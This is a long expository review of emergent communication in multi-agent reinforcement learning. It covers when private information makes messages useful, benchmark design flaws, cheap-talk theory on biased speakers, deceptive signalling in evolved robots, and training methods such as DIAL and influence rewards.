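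- With partial coupling, two robot arms grip a bar, lift it and carry it to a target that only one arm can see. Only friction joins the arms to the bar. The other arm's readings of the bar's position, speed and tilt, and of its partner's hand, are set to zero, because an arm that could see the bar could simply follow it.
- With rigid coupling, two humanoids carry a box by fixed handles. The program blinds the second humanoid in a similar way, but it can still sense its own joints, and the handles pass on every pull.

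Chauhan and Bera ran each task under four conditions. An oracle channel gives the listener the hidden information directly. A scripted sender transmits one of four symbols, one for each value. A learned sender has the same four symbols but must work out how to use them. A silent team has no channel. Both senders can transmit 2 bits per decision, just enough to name one of four values, so any gap between them cannot come from bandwidth. Each condition had 25 training runs with different random seeds. The table gives the average success rate.

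| Physical coupling | Oracle | Scripted sender | Learned sender | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.000 |
| Partial | 0.984 | 0.936 | 0.562 | 0.494 |
| Rigid | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

With rigid coupling, even perfect information adds only 0.001. The second humanoid can feel where its partner is going, and a message would come too late to matter. Chauhan and Bera note that earlier continuous-control work mostly split a single robot body between several agents, which is the most rigid coupling possible. Their evidence suggests that those researchers were looking for communication in settings where it could contribute almost nothing.

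With no coupling, the silent score of zero makes the channel look more valuable than it is, because the silent vehicles had learned to stand still and accept a small penalty at each step. A vehicle scripted to drive to one sector and look around finds the goal 24.2% of the time, so the channel is worth about 0.76. Even this figure may be too high. The scripted vehicle never reached a second sector, but a better driver might, since the vehicle can cover 6.4 m in the time allowed and visiting two neighbouring sectors from a start in the middle takes about 4.6 m.

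The information can raise the two arms' score by 0.490, and the scripted sender achieves 0.441 of that gain. The learned sender beats silence by only 0.068, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.400$). The silent arms score 0.494, about twice what guessing among the four possible targets would give, so the arm that knows the target can probably drag the bar there some of the time while the other holds on. The runs fell into two clusters, with some solving the task and others mostly failing. Averaged over the middle half of the runs, the scores are 1.000 for the scripted sender, 0.482 for the learned one and 0.368 for silence.

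RIAL, the reward-only method of Foerster and colleagues, did somewhat better. It scored 0.691 with the arms, which beat silence but was 0.245 below the scripted sender. A variant of DIAL scored 0.486, no better than silence. Letting the agents share a value estimate during training didn't help either, with a score of 0.531 over 11 runs.

### A listener first, then a speaker

To find out what was going wrong, Chauhan and Bera took arms trained with the scripted sender, so the listener already acted on a two-bit code. They replaced the script with an untrained speaker and continued training. Success reached 0.857, compared with 0.562 for teams that started from scratch. Of the 25 runs, 16 improved, 2 got worse and 7 tied.

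The channel can therefore carry a working code, and further training does not destroy it. The teams starting from scratch failed to find one, since a speaker and a listener must each learn while the other's behavior is still meaningless. However, the improvement of 0.295 overstates how much a ready-made listener helps, because the warm-started teams also inherited both arms' motor skills and trained for 15 million steps on top of the 15 million that had produced the listener.

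Where agents did learn codes, the codes worked well only between partners that had trained together. Chauhan and Bera took the 25 trained teams from the task with no coupling and paired each speaker with the listeners from every other team, which makes 600 pairs. Success fell from 0.980 with the original partner (self-play) to 0.144 with the new ones (cross-play). A vehicle that receives no messages succeeds at a rate of 0.242, so a listener does worse by acting on another team's code than by ignoring it.

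The symbols depended about equally on the goal's sector and on the direction in which the vehicle had to steer, and each team probably mixed the two in its own way. If the codes had differed only in which symbol stood for which sector, translating the symbols would have restored success. The best translation recovered only about 17% of the lost performance, and a shuffled control, which should have recovered nothing, recovered 9%.

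### What two bits should carry

Chauhan and Bera also prove that when a speaker's channel is too narrow for everything it sees, the best message depends on the speaker's observation only through how much better or worse each of the listener's actions would turn out to be.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best speaker's messages also varied with some other detail. A second speaker could ignore that detail and pick its messages at random, in the same proportions as the first. The listener would face the same odds, so the team would earn just as much, but the messages would carry less information. When bits are scarce, that saving is useful, so the first speaker cannot have been the best.

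In the four-door game with the safe payment of 0.6, a speaker with two symbols could use A for doors 1 and 2, and B for doors 3 and 4. This message carries a full bit about the goal's location but doesn't raise the listener's expected payoff, because opening one of the two remaining doors yields 0.5 on average and the listener takes the payment instead. The best two-symbol code, which singles out door 1, carries only 0.81 bits but raises the expected payoff by 0.1. In a small example from Chauhan and Bera, a code built to reconstruct what the speaker saw lost 47% of the channel's value compared with the best code of the same size. The theorem gives only the direction of this effect, so the 47% applies only to that example.

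The three tasks differ in their bodies and goals as well as in coupling, so comparing them cannot show that coupling alone made the difference. A cleaner test would compare the two arms with the bar visible and with it hidden. The program has a switch for this, but Chauhan and Bera report no runs with the bar visible, so it is only an inference from the design that hiding the bar created the need for messages. All the runs used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. A different learning algorithm or a longer run might find the code that these agents missed.

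### Benchmarks that reward a routine

Memorised routines undermined the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), one of the field's standard benchmarks. Each agent controls one army unit in a small battle against the game's built-in opponent. Units have limited sight and no message channel, so SMAC seemed a good test of teamwork with partial information.

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained agents that received only the time step and their own index number, so they could only play back a fixed sequence of actions. On several maps, these agents won about as often as agents with normal observations, and they failed to learn a good policy on only four of the 14 maps. Ellis and colleagues explain that every battle started with the same units in the same places and that the game has little randomness. If the start and the rules are fully deterministic, some fixed sequence of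 actions is optimal, so agents don't need the hidden information.

SMACv2 defines partial observability as meaningful if one agent sees something that bears on another's choice of action and that the other agent doesn't know and can't infer from its own observations. This definition combines all three conditions for a useful message. SMACv2 draws the units and their starting positions at random for each battle and gives each type of unit its true sight and attack ranges, subject to a minimum attack range. With these changes, agents that saw only the time step failed on every map.

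Randomness keeps agents from relying on a fixed routine, but it doesn't by itself make teammates' knowledge useful. Units in SMAC can see further than they can shoot, so they don't need teammates' reports to find enemies they can attack. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder version in which only the first unit to spot an enemy can see it. They also removed the list of legal actions that the game gives each agent, because it reveals which enemies are within range. With six units against five, teams came close to solving some maps when every unit could see the enemies in its range, but did poorly when only the first spotter could. The difference roughly indicates how much teams could gain by sharing sightings.

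Agents can also do without messages by settling on conventions. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) describes a game in which four agents each choose an action and guess the others' actions, and the team earns reward for correct guesses. Agents that could see their neighbours' previous actions scored between 9.6 and 10.0. Agents that could see nothing still scored between 8.9 and 9.2, because all four had settled on predictable patterns. A message about a partner's next action would add little for such a team. When scripted partners replaced two of the four, every type of agent scored below 5.

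Tessera and colleagues then trained agents from the start with two scripted partners that cycled through their actions. Each episode began at a random point in the cycle, so the agents could not rely on a prior agreement. Agents with memory learned to follow the cycles, and agents that saw nothing failed. The learning method was the same, so the difference came from the task.

In a later audit, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) found that memory improved scores in only 16 of 37 benchmark scenarios. They also estimated how much one agent's history helps to predict a teammate's action when the teammate's own history is already known. In a simplified copy of the StarCraft benchmark, the estimate was positive on six of nine original maps and two of three maps in the SMACv2 style. They conclude that the SMACv2 redesign may not have widened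 the information gap between teammates as intended.

That conclusion rests on three new maps and on a measure whose exact value is zero whenever agents act separately. Each agent's action then depends only on its own history and its own random draw, so once that history is fully known, a partner's history adds no information about the action. Positive estimates must come from accounting for the history imperfectly. They may still show that the two agents' situations are related, and they appeared in one of five layouts in the original Overcooked but nine of eleven in Overcooked V2, which hides information on purpose. They are weak evidence about whether SMACv2 worked, though, and the failure of the agents that saw only the time step is much stronger evidence.

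### Closing the other routes

A designer who wants agents to need messages can close each route, but usually has to make the world less lifelike to do it.

| Route | What the designer can change | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a partner | Fix the speaker in place, or hide the agents from each other | Rules out gesture and position, which animals and people use all the time |
| Feeling a shared object | Give the agents separate tasks, or blank out their readings of the object | An arm cannot sense the bar in its own grip |
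| Memory and routine | Draw goals, teams and starting positions at random | Little, though learning takes longer |
| Convention about actions | Bring in unfamiliar partners, or partners that start at random points | Little, but it can also prevent a shared code |
| Software leaks | Remove lists of legal actions and shuffle the order of objects | Agents waste time on impossible actions |

Changing partners often enough to stop agents from relying on each other's habits may also stop them from agreeing on what their symbols mean, because agents develop both the habits and the code by training together. Randomizing goals and starting positions is safer because it makes the speaker's knowledge unpredictable and still lets the pair agree on a code.

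Another option is to leave the side channel open but make it slow. Marocco and Nolfi (2006) describe agents that could tell two types of object apart by touch alone. The agents still evolved distinct signals for the two types, because a listener could act on a signal at once instead of spending time feeling the object. This keeps the world natural, but the only benefit of communicating is the time saved, and a learning algorithm can easily miss so small a reward.

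Whichever option a designer chooses, they could test whether it worked by comparing runs with and without messages, each with the side channel open and closed. The difference between the silent teams' results with the channel open and closed shows how much it was providing. If messages help only when the side channel is closed, the agents were getting the same information through it when it was open.

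## Why speak truthfully, and why listen

In the four-door game, speaker and listener earned the same reward, so the speaker had no reason to mislead. Suppose instead that the speaker earns 1 whenever the listener opens a wrong door. The speaker still knows something that would change the listener's best action, and no side channel reveals it. But the speaker would send any trusting listener to the wrong door, and could exploit any other rule the listener adopted for reading the messages. In the only stable outcome, the messages carry no usable information and the listener guesses. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) notes that the same result holds for every game in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

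Incentives are therefore a separate condition from information. A shared reward meets this condition automatically because whatever helps the listener helps the speaker equally. The team's best code is then stable, although the agents may still fail to find it.

Speakers and listeners usually share only some interests. Sobel (2007), in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, gives two requirements for a free message to mean anything. Speakers who know different things must want different actions from the listener, and speaker and listener must have some interest in common. Job interviews can fail the first requirement, as in an MIT OpenCourseWare example where a firm asks applicants how good they are and they all say they are good because they all want the job.

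Selfish agents can have reason both to speak truthfully and to listen. Dean (2017) describes villagers who each know only their own cost of hunting, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to slightly above 1. A hunt is worth 1 to each villager but succeeds only if everyone joins. Without talking, nobody hunts, because each villager doubts that the others will join. If they first announce "yes" or "no", those with a cost of at most 1 can say yes, and everyone hunts if all say yes. A villager whose cost is above 1 gains nothing by lying, since they would not want to hunt even if everyone joined. With two villagers and costs up to 1.25, the hunt goes ahead 64% of the time.

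### How much a biased speaker can say

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens between full agreement and full conflict. In the standard example, the speaker sees a state $\theta$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It sends a free message, and the listener picks a number $a$. Their rewards are

$$u_{\text{listener}} = -(a-\theta)^2, \qquad u_{\text{speaker}} = -(a-\theta-b)^2.$$

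The listener wants to choose a number that matches the state, while the speaker wants that number to be higher by a bias $b$, which both of them know. For example, an adviser might always want slightly more spending than the minister does.

Exact honesty cannot last. If the listener believed every report, the speaker would report $\theta + b$ and get exactly what it wanted. Vague messages can survive, however. Suppose the speaker says only which of $N$ intervals contains the state. The listener's best reply is the midpoint of that interval. For the code to be stable, a speaker whose state lies on the boundary $\theta_n$ must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so the two midpoints must be equally far from $\theta_n + b$:

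$$\theta_n + b - \frac{\theta_{n-1}+\theta_n}{2} = \frac{\theta_n+\theta_{n+1}}{2} - \theta_n - b.$$

Rearranged, this makes each interval longer than the one below it by $4b$. If the first interval has length $x$, the $N$ lengths add up to $Nx + 2N(N-1)b$, which must equal 1. Since $x$ has to be positive, a code with $N$ distinct messages exists only if

$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1.$$

With $b = 1/20$, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the pair can use at most three.

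| Message | States it covers | Listener's action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Middle | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

The messages are vaguest at the top of the range, where the speaker would most like the listener to go. They still cut the listener's average loss from 0.083 with no information to 0.016. Two agents with identical interests would divide the range into equal thirds and lose 0.009. The speaker also gains from the unequal code, since its loss falls from 0.086 to 0.018. Wolitzky shows that with these rewards both sides always prefer the more informative code.

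Two messages would require $2 \times 2 \times 1 \times b < 1$, but with $b = 1/4$ the left side equals 1. The first interval then has zero length, so the speaker can convey no information.

Like Lewis's game, this one has a pooling equilibrium, and it exists at every bias, including zero. The speaker always sends the same symbol and the listener always picks 0.5. Economists call this babbling, and untrained agents start close to it.

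Honesty is easier to sustain when the state can take only a few values. Wolitzky considers a state that can be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. If the state is 0 and the speaker's bias is 3/16, the speaker gains by claiming 1/4, because the listener then lands 1/16 from the speaker's favourite number instead of 3/16. With a bias below 1/8, even the smallest lie would leave the listener further from that number than the truth would, so the speaker reports the state exactly. Experiments with a handful of objects may therefore make communication between selfish agents look easier than it would be in a finer-grained world.

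Speakers can also be truthful about one thing while biased about another. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller who earns the same from either of two products wants only to make a sale. The seller can still truthfully say which product is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

### Bargaining over fruit

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, tested selfish learners. Two agents divide a random pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent has a hidden value, from 0 to 10, for each kind of item. The agents take turns proposing a division or accepting their partner's last proposal. If they run out of turns, both get nothing. The limit varies randomly between 4 and 10 turns, because with a fixed limit the agent making the last offer could demand nearly everything.

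Cao and colleagues tested two communication channels separately. The proposal channel shows each agent its partner's proposed division, which binds the proposer if the partner accepts. The linguistic channel carries cheap talk in strings of symbols that have no initial meaning. Selfish agents earned their own share, and prosocial agents earned the sum of both shares. The table gives the average joint reward over 20 training runs, as a fraction of the maximum.

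| Agents | Cheap talk only | Both channels | No channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Prosocial | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Cheap talk did not help selfish agents, whose messages were mostly one symbol repeated. Prosocial agents used it well. A classifier reading their messages recovered the second agent's hidden values 81% of the time, where chance is 20%. It did little better than chance on the first agent's values, so one agent had become the speaker and the other the listener. But the gain over silence was only 0.04, because a silent prosocial pair already does well if one agent takes everything it values.

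Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. They also cited Crawford and Sobel as showing that we should expect no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. This overstates the theorem, which allows three messages at $b = 1/20$ and rules out informative messages only when $b$ is at least $1/4$.

Another explanation is the rules of the game. When only the linguistic channel is open, an agent must accept or reject a division it cannot see, so its partner does best to claim the whole pool every time, regardless of the messages. Knowing what the other agent likes then doesn't change anyone's best action, so cheap talk has no value for selfish agents here. Cao and colleagues found that the selfish agents did claim everything on each turn. When proposals are visible, an agent has to offer something its partner will accept, and in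 that setting selfish pairs divided the items fairly evenly.

### Turning the conflict up by degrees

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) studies agents whose interests partly conflict. The speaker sees a target on a circle and sends a message, and the listener picks a direction. Each agent's loss is the angle between that direction and its own target. The two targets differ by a fixed bias, from 0° (full agreement) to 180° (full conflict). Without communication, each agent's average loss is 90°.

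The two agents' losses always add up to at least the bias, so a code that shared the benefit evenly could reduce each loss to half the bias. Agents trained with standard reinforcement learning learned to communicate when their interests partly conflicted, and they communicated less as the bias grew. Communication failed once the bias reached about 120°, even though sharing the benefit evenly would still have cut each agent's loss from 90° to 60°.

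These agents also did better than equilibrium theory predicts. On a circle, each interval would have to be $4b$ longer than the last all the way round, which is impossible. No fixed code is stable at any bias above zero, because one agent could always gain by shifting it. Learning agents can apparently maintain a useful code while both keep adjusting.

The paper also separates communication from manipulation, in which one agent uses messages to gain at the other's expense. A manipulated listener still shows positive listening, so that measure alone does not distinguish the two. When the experimenters returned to the bargaining game, they found that communication emerged only if both agents benefited from it. A slight change to the rule for ending a negotiation was enough to get selfish agents to communicate.

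### Rival teams

Competition can also come from another team. In *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained two teams side by side on a game in which one agent must name two attributes of an object, such as its colour and shape, by questioning a partner who can see it. They made the teams rivals by increasing the penalty for a wrong answer tenfold if the other team answered correctly, by letting each team overhear the other, or by showing each team the other's task. At test time, each team worked alone on new objects.

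The main result is a rise in test accuracy from 45.6% for a single pair to 78.3% for the best winning team. But the winning team is by definition the better of two, so the fairer comparison is with two pairs that trained separately.

| Training | Better team | Worse team | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate pairs | 57.8% | 38.3% | 48% |
| Overhearing | 65.7% | 23.1% | 44% |
| Relative penalties | 68.5% | 43.8% | 56% |
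| Relative penalties and overhearing | 78.3% | 28.3% | 53% |

Rivalry mostly widened the gap between the teams, and the averages changed little compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of about 11 to 29 points). *Emergent Communication under Competition* objects that these teams are really cooperative. That is right as far as honesty is concerned, because messages passed only between partners with identical rewards, so no speaker had a reason to mislead its listener.

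### Food, poison and relatives

*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) gives a clear test of who benefits from a signal, using evolution instead of reinforcement learning. It simulated colonies of ten robots in a square arena, three metres across, with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and robots could tell them apart only at close range. Robots gained points near food and lost them near poison. Each robot could flash a blue light without losing points. Only eight robots could fit around the food, so a robot that signalled its location could attract competitors for the space.

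Floreano and colleagues evolved colonies of robots for 500 generations. Colonies consisted either of clones or of unrelated robots, and the next generation came either from the 200 best individuals or from all the robots in the 20 best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, with a baseline in which the robots could not signal because their lights did not work.

The lights improved colony scores in three of the four combinations. When colonies of clones were selected as a group, robots in 12 runs signalled near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight runs they signalled near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Signalling food worked better, with an average score of 260 against 197, but no run switched from one code to the other in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal or only its response would have disrupted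 communication.

When robots were unrelated and selected individually, colonies that could signal with light did worse than colonies that couldn't. Robots flashed far from the food, and in 17 of 20 runs others still approached the light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots first flashed at random. Robots gathered at the food, so there was more blue light there, and approaching it helped others find food. Once robots responded to light this way, a robot could gain by drawing others elsewhere.

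In the other three combinations, a robot's genes benefited when its colony-mates ate, because the mates carried the same genes or because whole colonies reproduced together. In ordinary reinforcement learning, sharing a network doesn't reward agents for helping each other. If REINFORCE updates each copy's messages using only that copy's own reward, a speaker gets no credit for helping a listener.

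Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied the unrelated, individually chosen robots in more detail. They measured how well blue light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random flashing and crowding raised this measure to 0.12 by generation 16. Evolution then favoured robots that stayed dark near the food, and the measure fell steeply until generation 46. It never reached zero, and robots remained slightly attracted to blue light through generation 500.

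Mitri and colleagues explain that the pressure to suppress flashing at the food weakens as suppression spreads. The light becomes less informative, so other robots respond to it less, and a robot loses less by flashing there. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never flashed at the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. Even rivals therefore have a reason to keep listening, as long as signals still carry some information.

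### Does language need cooperation?

These results support a weaker claim than Cao and colleagues make. Selfish agents on the circle learned to communicate, and the robots that did not were ones whose signals could only attract competitors. For a code to develop, the speaker must gain from the listener's informed response at least some of the time. Full cooperation guarantees this, but partly shared interests can be enough.

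There is similar evidence from agents that already share a language. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of AI agents claimed shares of a limited supply. In the most competitive condition, cheap talk raised joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2%, partly because pairs that could talk were far less likely to claim more than existed. Because these agents did not have to invent a code, the result shows that talk can be useful under conflict, but not that it would emerge there.

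### Penalties, proof and reputation

A designer can also change the penalty for lying. A fixed penalty per message does not discourage lies, because it is the same for true and false reports. It mainly pushes agents towards short codes. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most theory had studied either messages that carry no penalty or messages that can withhold the truth but not falsify it. A penalty that grows with the size of the lie is between these two cases.

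Even a tiny penalty of this kind can rule out babbling. With $b = 1/20$ and a state of 0, a speaker in a babbling pair gets an action of 0.5 when it wants 0.05. It would do better to reveal the state, since the listener would then pick 0. In the three-message code it gets 0.067, which is closer to 0.05 than the 0 it would get by revealing the state. Sobel shows that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the only equilibria that survive are those in which a speaker in state 0 would not gain by revealing it. In the uniform example, that leaves only the most informative equilibrium.

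The difficulty for emergent communication is that a message can only be a lie if it has a literal meaning, and the symbols have none at first. Sobel describes a version by Chen that avoids penalties by having a few speakers always report truthfully and a few listeners always believe what they are told. A designer could similarly mix scripted senders into the population, which would give the symbols a meaning that selfish agents could then use to inform or deceive.

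Letting speakers prove their claims is even more effective. If speakers can prove that their state is at least as high as they say, those with the highest state will do so. The listener then assumes that anyone without such proof has a lower state, which gives speakers with the next highest state a reason to prove theirs, and so on until every state is known. Binding proposals in the bargaining game are similar because an agent cannot offer one division and impose another.

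Repeated play might let agents punish lying, and Cao and colleagues conjecture that it would help, but their agents played single games with no memory of earlier ones. The researchers did test the effect of identifying partners, by training one agent against a community of ten in which one or five were prosocial. When a selfish agent that moved first could see proposals and identify its partners, its score against the single prosocial agent rose from 0.81 to 0.96, because it could better exploit that agent's generosity. For reputation to encourage honesty, a liar's future partners must be able not only to identify it but also to refuse to deal with it or retaliate.

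### Setting the rewards

The most direct control is how much of its partner's reward each agent receives. Suppose each earns its own reward plus $\beta$ times its partner's. In Crawford and Sobel's example, the speaker's favourite action becomes $\theta + b/(1+\beta)$ and the listener's becomes $\theta + \beta b/(1+\beta)$, so the bias between them shrinks to

$$b\,\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}.$$

When the bias is $b = 1/4$, no message is informative. A share of $\beta = 1/4$ reduces the bias to 0.15, which allows two messages, and a share of 2/3 reduces it to 1/20, which allows three. At $\beta = 1$ the conflict disappears. If only the speaker receives a share, the bias falls to $b/(1+\beta)$, so even a speaker that values both rewards equally keeps a bias of 1/8 and can use only two messages.

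A designer who wants to study conflict should keep it well below the level at which communication no longer offers gains, since the agents on the circle stopped communicating long before that point. The joint score can rise even when the listener does worse than it would without communication, and such a listener will do better once it learns to ignore the channel. Comparing each agent's own reward with what it earns without communication shows whether this is happening.

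## Why a useful channel can go unused

A team can share one reward, hold private information that matters and have only one channel for passing it on, and still finish training without a code. Chauhan and Bera's two robot arms came close to this. A scripted code worked well, which showed that the channel was useful, but teams that had to invent a code by trial and error did little better than silent teams.

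### Neither agent can gain by going first

In Lewis's game with two equally likely states, two symbols and two acts, the team earns 1 if the act matches the state. The speaker sends symbol 1 with probability $\tfrac12 + x_1$ in state 1 and $\tfrac12 + x_2$ in state 2. The listener takes act 1 with probability $\tfrac12 + y_1$ after symbol 1 and $\tfrac12 + y_2$ after symbol 2. All four numbers are zero when both agents choose at random.

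In state 1, the listener takes act 1 with probability

$$(\tfrac12 + x_1)(\tfrac12 + y_1) + (\tfrac12 - x_1)(\tfrac12 + y_2) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(y_1 + y_2) + x_1(y_1 - y_2).$$

The same expression holds in state 2 with $x_2$ in place of $x_1$, except that act 1 is now wrong. Averaging the chance of success over the two states removes the middle term:

$$S = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 (x_1 - x_2)(y_1 - y_2).$$

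The first bracket, $u$, measures how much the speaker's symbols depend on the state. The second, $v$, measures how much the listener's acts depend on the symbol. Because the formula multiplies them, success stays at 1/2 if either is zero, so even a perfect code doesn't help if the listener ignores it. If both are 0.1, success rises only to 0.505, the level the speaker and listener reached after their lucky first round with the circle and the square.

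The random starting point is therefore balanced but unstable. If both agents follow the slope of $S$, $u$ grows at a rate proportional to $v$, and $v$ at a rate proportional to $u$. Unless their initial leanings cancel out, the two grow together exponentially. A pair that begins with $u = v = 0.01$ takes as long to get from 0.01 to 0.1 as from 0.1 to a perfect code, and during that first half it succeeds less than 50.5% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds, chance alone typically moves the success rate by half a percentage point, about as much as the pair improves during that first half.

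Foerster and colleagues noted that a useful message earns the speaker a reward only if the listener already interprets it correctly. Otherwise, the speaker learns not to send it again. Researchers call this the joint exploration problem.

### When silence becomes stable

Now let state 1 occur 90% of the time. The same calculation gives

$$S = \tfrac12 + 0.4(y_1 + y_2) + (0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2)(y_1 - y_2).$$

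While the speaker is still sending random symbols, the listener gains by raising both $y_1$ and $y_2$, until it takes act 1 whatever it hears. The team then succeeds 90% of the time. At that point $y_1 - y_2 = 0$, so nothing the speaker does affects the reward. Nor does the listener have a reason to change. It should take act 2 after symbol 2 only if state 2 is then the likelier one, which requires

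$$0.1(\tfrac12 - x_2) > 0.9(\tfrac12 - x_1).$$

When state 1 occurs 90% of the time, act 2 is the better response to symbol 2 only if the speaker sends that symbol more than nine times as often in state 2 as in state 1. A slight difference is no longer enough, and a listener that tries act 2 before the speaker reaches that ratio only loses reward. A full code would always succeed and raise the expected reward by 0.1, but the team never learns it. Any imbalance between the states creates this trap, though a smaller imbalance makes it easier to escape. If state 1 occurs 60% of the time, the ratio only has to exceed 1.5.

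*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) gives the general result that if a task has a single, deterministic best policy without communication, a listener should ignore any speaker that is close enough to random.

They add that a common training aid makes this worse. To keep agents exploring, many programs add a bonus to the reward, equal to $\lambda$ times the entropy of each agent's choices. In the game with equal states, and with entropy in nats, this bonus falls by about $\lambda(u^2 + v^2)/2$ as the agents move slightly away from the random point. If $u = v$, the reward plus the bonus changes by $u^2(\tfrac12 - \lambda)$, so any $\lambda$ above 1/2 pulls the pair back to random. With $n$ states and $n$ symbols, the threshold drops to $1/n$. With 100 states and 100 symbols, a bonus weight above 0.01 makes silence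 stable even if every state is equally likely.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that a run like this has converged to the wrong equilibrium, so a better optimiser would not fix it. It suggests that a small penalty on messages can steer agents to the right equilibrium. A flat penalty would not do that in the 90% game, because a speaker whose listener ignores its messages would always send whichever symbol has the lower penalty.

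### Passing the listener's error back to the speaker

The first remedy to work with deep networks was DIAL, in which the listener's error flows back through the channel during training. Foerster and colleagues use a small example to explain why this helps. Two agents each see a random bit, agent 1 sends one bit, and agent 2 picks one of two actions. The team wins or loses 1 depending on whether the sum of the two random bits and the action is even or odd. Before the agents share a code, agent 2 can't infer agent 1's bit, so either action earns zero on average, and so does any message agent 1 sends.

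In DIAL, agent 1's update multiplies agent 2's prediction error by how sensitive that prediction is to the message. Both factors change with what agent 2 sees and does, so the products need not cancel. An untrained network's output nearly always depends slightly on its inputs, which is enough to give agent 1's update a direction.

Their main test was the switch riddle. Prisoners sit in separate cells, and each day a warden puts a randomly chosen prisoner in a room with a light switch. The switch is the only channel and holds one bit. A prisoner in the room may announce that everyone has been there, which earns the team 1 if true and −1 if false. If nobody makes the announcement within $4n - 6$ days, where $n$ is the number of prisoners, the team earns nothing. With four prisoners, a single agent has $4^{88{,}572}$ possible policies.

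With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. With four, DIAL with a shared network did best, and RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents without a switch. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zaiem and Bennequin, 2019) compares DIAL with an earlier method that passed no gradient between agents. With four prisoners, both usually reached about 90% of the best possible reward, but DIAL took about 1,000 episodes and the earlier method about 20,000.

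That 90% is less impressive beside what a silent team can earn. With four prisoners and ten days, the probability that all of them have visited by the last day is 0.78. A team that ignores the switch and always makes the announcement on the last day averages 0.56, which is 72% of what a team with full knowledge would earn. Like the 90% game, the riddle lets a team earn a decent reward without communicating.

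DIAL also has limits. It needs access to both networks during training, and the variant that Chauhan and Bera tried on their robot arms did no better than no communication.

### Paying for signalling, listening or influence

Eccles and colleagues kept the agents separate and gave each one a training term that moves it away from the random point. The signalling term rewards a speaker for using all its symbols about equally overall but much less randomly in any particular situation. The listening term rewards a listener whose action probabilities differ from what they would be with the messages blanked out. In the formula for $S$, the signalling term pushes $u$ away from zero and the listening term does the same for $v$. Either one gives the other agent a nonzero gradient to learn from.

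In their first game, each agent sees a handwritten digit, the speaker sends one of 20 symbols, and the listener must name the sum of the digits. A team that doesn't communicate earns 0.1. In 50 runs without either term, no team ever scored above 0.2. The share of runs that passed 0.2 was 88% with the listening term, 98% with the signalling term, and 100% with both. The successful teams were right at least 92% of the time on average. The researchers also tracked how much each agent could gain from the channel, given its partner's current behaviour. The listener's possible gain rose first with the signalling term, and the speaker's rose first with the listening term, as the formula predicts.

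Their second game, Treasure Hunt, lasts 500 steps. One agent can easily find a treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but cannot reach it, and the other can reach it but has to search for it. The share of runs that beat every silent run was 28% with neither term, 84% with the signalling term alone, 64% with the listening term alone and 94% with both. However, many of the codes were poor. In a typical successful run, the finder reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel.

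The signalling term could also make the useful code in the 90% game harder to learn, because the term favours using both symbols equally and that code uses one symbol nine times in ten.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) rewards speakers for influencing listeners. A speaker gets a higher reward when the listener's action probabilities after the message differ more from their average over all the messages the speaker could have sent. The paper tests this in Cleanup and Harvest, two games in which agents with separate rewards share a limited supply of apples. Agents that learned to send messages from the task reward alone showed almost no coordination through them. Agents with the influence reward learned faster and collected more as a group for most of training. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the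 message policy no task reward.

Jaques and colleagues argue that messages must be useful to the listener to influence it, because the listener learns from task reward alone and can ignore empty messages. In their experiments, agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The correlations pool 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, so they could also come from settings that speed up learning in general.

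This idea did less well in later tests. When Eccles and colleagues gave speakers an influence reward in the digit game, none of the 50 runs produced a code. The reward also brought no significant improvement in Treasure Hunt. A possible reason is that when $v = 0$ in the formula, no symbol has any influence, so the speaker earns no influence reward. Even if the listener does react, the speaker can influence it by sending a striking symbol unrelated to what the speaker sees.

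### Steady speakers

Another approach is to make the speaker's messages consistent enough for the listener to learn from. *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (Bogin, Geva and Berant, 2018) uses a small grid world in which only the speaker sees the goal, such as "bring two yellow blocks to the drop zone". The speaker sends one string of up to 20 symbols, and the listener must carry out a long series of moves. An untrained speaker sends different strings in nearly identical situations, so the listener can't learn what any of them mean.

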